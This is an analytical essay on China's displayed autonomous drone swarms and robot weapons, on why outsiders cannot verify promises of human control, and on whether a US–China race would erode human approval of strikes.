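On 25 March 2026, Chinese state television showed a test of Atlas, a drone swarm made by the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC). Each launch vehicle carries 48 drones, and one command vehicle can reportedly manage 96, according to SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft*. In the test, the swarm had to pick out a command vehicle from three similar-looking targets. In CCTV+'s *China-Drone Swarm Operations System* (2026), an engineer announces that the swarm has "autonomously identified the command vehicle" and adds, "Next, we will carry out an autonomous strike."

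That "we" could mean that the crew approved the attack after the swarm had chosen its target, or the engineer may have been narrating for the camera. The identification is weak evidence of the swarm's ability, because a program picking at random among three targets would be right a third of the time. Five correct choices in a row, with the targets rearranged each time, would be stronger evidence, because that would happen by luck only once in 243 attempts. SlashGear notes that nobody has independently verified the claims about Atlas.

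CETC's own assessment is more cautious. *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang Rui, Global Times, 2026) summarises an article by the company's research institute. The institute describes swarms of identical drones as mature, but says swarms still need to get better at recognising small targets in cluttered surroundings. It also complains of hype in the industry and asks for more testing in realistic drills. A manufacturer has little reason to invent such weaknesses, though it has reason to ask for more research money.

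CETC also calls "fully autonomous online evolution" the next frontier for swarms. This goal doesn't contradict China's proposed ban, which covers only learning that exceeds human expectations. But this part of the ban is less hypothetical than it looked, because at least one large state-owned company wants weapons that learn by themselves.

The National University of Defense Technology has shown a larger swarm. In January 2026, state television reported that one soldier could control more than 200 of its drones, according to NDTV's *Chinese Army Showcases 200-Drone Swarm Controlled By Single Operator*. A researcher said drones facing interference could plan their own routes and keep searching. Il Giornale's *200 droni, 1 soldato* reports that they can switch to an autonomous offline mode and guide loitering munitions.

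This claim matters most for China's stated limits because China's 2022 paper requires that people be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time. A drone that searches offline but waits for the link to return before attacking could meet that condition, while one that attacks offline couldn't unless its operator had another way to stop it. The published accounts don't make clear which kind the university has built.

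Hongshan is a management system that connects drones, ground vehicles and boats from different manufacturers. Its maker claims the upgraded version offers AI-generated strike plans along with "effective control and traceability", according to Global Times' *Upgraded China-made autonomous mission management system to debut at Airshow China 2026*. The company planned to send commands from the air show in Zhuhai to a base in Inner Mongolia, about 2,600 kilometres away. The Chinese military commentator Song Zhongping told the newspaper that the remote machines need to make their own decisions to compensate for satellite delays. A half-second delay is a good reason to let a drone avoid a hillside by itself but a poor reason to let it choose whom to attack, since most targets will still be there half a second later.

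Before the same air show, Chinese media announced a humanoid robot soldier that can patrol by itself or work by remote control. The Russian news site 72news.ru reports a demonstration in which the robot copied a Chinese reporter, raising its left arm when he raised his. Copying is a form of remote control, so the demonstration isn't evidence of autonomy. The accompanying "robot wolf" can carry weapons and attack like a kamikaze drone. FDD (2026), an American think tank that favours a tough policy towards China, insists that such wolves aren't "propaganda props" and expects they would most likely be used in Taiwan. FDD's argument is about China's intentions and offers little evidence of how the wolves choose targets.

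| System | Claim | What China has shown | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | Finds and strikes a target autonomously | A televised test with three targets | Whether anyone approved the strike |
| University swarm | One soldier controls over 200 drones; keeps searching when jammed | Televised tests with a soldier or researcher at a screen | Whether jammed drones attack |
| Hongshan | AI-generated strike plans with "effective control" | Coordinated flights by the original version in 2024 | Who approves the plans |
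| Robot soldier | Patrols by itself | Copying a person's movements | Whether it can fight at all |

### Why outsiders can't check the limits

Suppose an Atlas drone has two settings. In the first, when it finds a command vehicle, it circles above, sends the operator a picture and waits for her to click to approve the strike. In the second, it dives immediately. The body, camera and warhead are the same in both. An engineer could switch all 96 drones to the second setting the night before a battle and switch them back before an inspector arrived.

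Arms control has usually relied on things that people can count. During the Cold War, satellites could photograph missile silos and inspectors could watch workers cut up bombers. Inspectors today could count Atlas launchers too, but they couldn't tell the setting from the total.

A tender is evidence that some unit wanted a capability, but not that any company delivered it. A parade is evidence that an object exists, though it may be a mock-up. The FH-97A combat drone appeared at the 2026 air show with air force markings, but UA.News' *China shows apparently full-sized FH-97A drone in Zhuhai* points out that markings don't prove the drone has entered service or completed its tests. Edited footage of a successful test is evidence that the weapon worked at least once, in conditions its makers chose. Báo Mới's *Triển lãm Chu Hải 2026* notes that a drone able to fly a programmed scenario may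 still be unable to organise an attack when an enemy jams it.

The number of operators is a better clue. If one soldier controls 200 drones and many find targets at once, she can't properly examine each target. But most of the drones may be scouts and decoys, or the swarm may be attacking a single ship, which would need only one decision.

Captured or exported weapons would reveal much more. Engineers who recovered a crashed drone might be able to read its software and learn whether it could attack without a link to an operator. A foreign customer would receive training and manuals. HotNews.ro's *China se pregătește să își etaleze roboții-soldați și cele mai moderne avioane* reports that analysts expect China to export one new fighter, which has crewed and uncrewed versions, to customers such as Pakistan. However, the exported aircraft might run different software from China's own.

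Arms control researchers have proposed a partial remedy, in which each weapon keeps a sealed record of its attacks and its operator's orders. The state would publish a digital fingerprint of the records at the time, so that it couldn't rewrite them after a disputed incident. This could help settle whether a person approved a particular strike, but it wouldn't show that the state had no drones without recorders, and a government at war would be reluctant to open the records.

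Nobody outside the PLA can currently verify from public evidence whether it keeps China's promises on human control.

### The same test for Western weapons

Western weapons present the same problem. Britain's Dual Mode Brimstone missile can follow a laser that someone points at the target, or find a target with its own radar. The crew chooses the mode before firing, so nobody can tell from a photograph of the missile under an aircraft's wing how the crew will use it. The Pentagon planned to buy thousands of cheap, expendable drones under its Replicator programme. Outsiders can't see the settings of those drones or of China's.

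American tenders can sound at least as alarming as Chinese ones. OODA Loop's *Robotics*, an automated list of procurement notices, includes a US Navy solicitation for a "self-replicating evolutionary agentic SI swarming force". ("SI" is the Trump administration's preferred abbreviation for superintelligence.) If the PLA had published a tender with this title, many analysts would cite it as evidence that China wanted self-improving killer robots. But the listing's description doesn't mention lethal force, and a research office may fund an idea that never becomes a weapon. Chinese titles deserve the same caution.

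Outsiders know more about the American rules than the Chinese ones. Because the Pentagon publishes Directive 3000.09, they can tell which American official should have reviewed an autonomous weapon, but they cannot tell which Chinese official should have. They also cannot tell whether a particular American or Chinese drone waited for approval.

### The United States as a model and a reason to hurry

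Chinese writers on military AI often refer to the United States. In *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* (2025), Jinghan Zeng studied 140 Chinese academic articles from 1988 to 2022 with both "intelligent" and "military" in their titles. Ninety of them mentioned the United States, which came up more often than all other countries combined.

Zeng argues that these articles present the United States both as a model whose ideas, policies and even vocabulary China can borrow, and as a rival whose progress makes delay dangerous. The earliest article, from 1988, described American decision-support software and urged China to feel "some sense of urgency".

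Chinese interest in military AI was slight until 2015 and then grew quickly. The Pentagon had announced its Third Offset strategy in late 2014, and many Chinese strategists took it as a plan to use AI to keep America's military lead. In 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and the White House published two reports on AI. China issued its own national AI plan in July 2017, and some foreign analysts noticed strong similarities to the American documents.

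Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defense University argued that falling behind in AI would be worse than falling behind in machinery or computer networks. A country can catch up in those over time, he wrote, but with AI, "Once we can't catch up, we may never catch up," because a war might come first. Li Hao and Du Yanbo disagreed, warning that adopting AI on the basis of vague hopes could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder". Zeng found few others who gave such warnings.

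Zeng found almost no sceptics, partly because of how he chose the articles. He acknowledges that people who put "intelligent" and "military" in a title are usually enthusiasts. The timing doesn't prove that American policy caused China's. AlphaGo's victory would have impressed Chinese generals even if the Pentagon had announced nothing, and China had AI programmes before 2016. But the Chinese writers say they are responding to the United States, which is good evidence of how they justify their plans. The study stops in 2022, so it can't show whether Chinese writers still think China is so far behind.

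Zeng suggests that if China copies American practice, Washington could encourage restraint by setting a good example on testing and human control. But China could also copy bad practices. Since Hegseth's memo of January 2026, a PLA officer who wanted to skip a test could cite the Pentagon as a precedent.

### Whether a race would erode human control

Zeng fears that competition will lead states to cut short the testing of AI weapons and field them before they understand the consequences. If this appears to work, others will copy it, and even the state that moved first will lose its advantage. Applied to human control, the argument runs:

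1. Asking a person to approve each attack costs time.
2. An army that stops asking will therefore gain an advantage over one that doesn't.
3. Neither army can verify what the other is doing.
4. So each will stop asking, for fear that the other already has.
5. Both will end up with less control and no advantage.

The second step is the crucial one. Suppose each army scores its situation out of four, as in this table.

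| Choice | If the rival keeps human approval | If the rival drops it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep human approval | 3 | 1 |
| Drop it, and the weapons work well | 4 | 2 |
| Drop it, and failures cost two points | 2 | 0 |

If the weapons work well, an army scores one point more by dropping approval, whatever its rival does. Both armies will therefore drop it and score two each, although they would have scored three each by keeping it. If the weapons often miss or hit friendly troops, an army does worse by dropping approval, whatever its rival does, so it has no reason to join the race.

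So the argument becomes stronger as the weapons improve. An army has less reason to prevent mistakes that kill civilians than mistakes that lose battles, so competition is most likely to weaken the checks that protect civilians.

The first step holds for a ship under missile attack but hardly for a bombing raid planned days ahead. Even where speed matters, an army can let a more junior person decide instead of a machine. DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) reports that writers in PLA Daily have complained that drone warfare is too fast for China's chain of command, and that they cite Delta, Ukraine's battlefield software. American analysts doubt that the Party will let officers make such decisions. If they are right, Party control could push the PLA towards automation by preventing it from delegating decisions to more junior people.

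Jamming, like an AI race, puts pressure on human control. An operator can't approve anything if an enemy jams the link, even if that enemy has no AI. The university swarm's offline mode is a response to jamming, and China would have wanted it even if the United States had no AI programme, so an agreement to slow the race would leave this pressure in place.

The third step is well founded. Each government can assume the worst from the other's tenders and parades, and neither can easily prove those suspicions wrong. But suspicion doesn't make an arms race inevitable, since Xi and Biden made their promise on nuclear launches without any way to verify it.

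Evidence that competition has already reduced control is stronger for the United States than for China. In his memo, Hegseth explicitly gives speed as the reason for accepting risk. China's tenders often allow only three to six months for a project, but these projects are mostly small experiments, so the short deadlines aren't evidence of quick deployment.

### Deception, division or loose limits

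Two weeks after Jiang Bin objected to letting algorithms decide who lives and dies, state television showed an engineer announcing an "autonomous strike". The contrast has several possible explanations.

China has shown these weapons openly, though some critics would call its promises of restraint a deception meant to slow its rivals while it builds them. CCTV+ offered the Atlas footage to broadcasters outside mainland China, which a government trying to hide such weapons would be unlikely to do. Collin Koh, a security researcher in Singapore quoted by HotNews.ro, regards the air show as strategic signalling. China may want foreign diplomats to believe in its restraint and foreign generals to fear its drones, which is opportunistic but isn't concealment. It could still be hiding weapons that are more autonomous than the ones it displays, and public evidence can't rule this out.

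Another possible explanation is that China's institutions are divided. Diplomats write the UN papers, companies such as CETC want contracts, and engineers want to show what their machines can do. CSET's *Harnessed Lightning*, an earlier study of PLA contracts from 2020, contrasts PLA officers who had serious reservations about lethal autonomous weapons with military-affiliated laboratories. Division would explain why the two messages came so close together, but it explains less well why the contrast has lasted since at least 2018. The Party commands the diplomats, the army and state television, and could have made them agree by now, so its leaders at least seem content with the inconsistency.

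The simplest explanation is that China's limits are loose enough to permit nearly everything it has shown. Its proposed ban covers only weapons that have all five listed features, and none of the displayed systems clearly does. Its 2022 paper accepts highly autonomous weapons as long as people can suspend them, and Atlas's crew may be able to do that. If so, what the diplomats say is consistent with what the engineers build, and foreigners were mistaken if they thought China had promised that a person would approve every shot.

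This explanation fits the evidence best, but it doesn't account for everything. Taken literally, Jiang's remark would forbid an autonomous strike on a crewed command vehicle, so either he was speaking loosely or the test was inconsistent with his position. The university swarm would also break China's standard if its drones attack after losing contact. A PLA tender requiring a weapon to keep attacking without a link would make deception or division a much more likely explanation. A PLA rule requiring jammed drones to hold their fire would be the best evidence yet that China means what it says.
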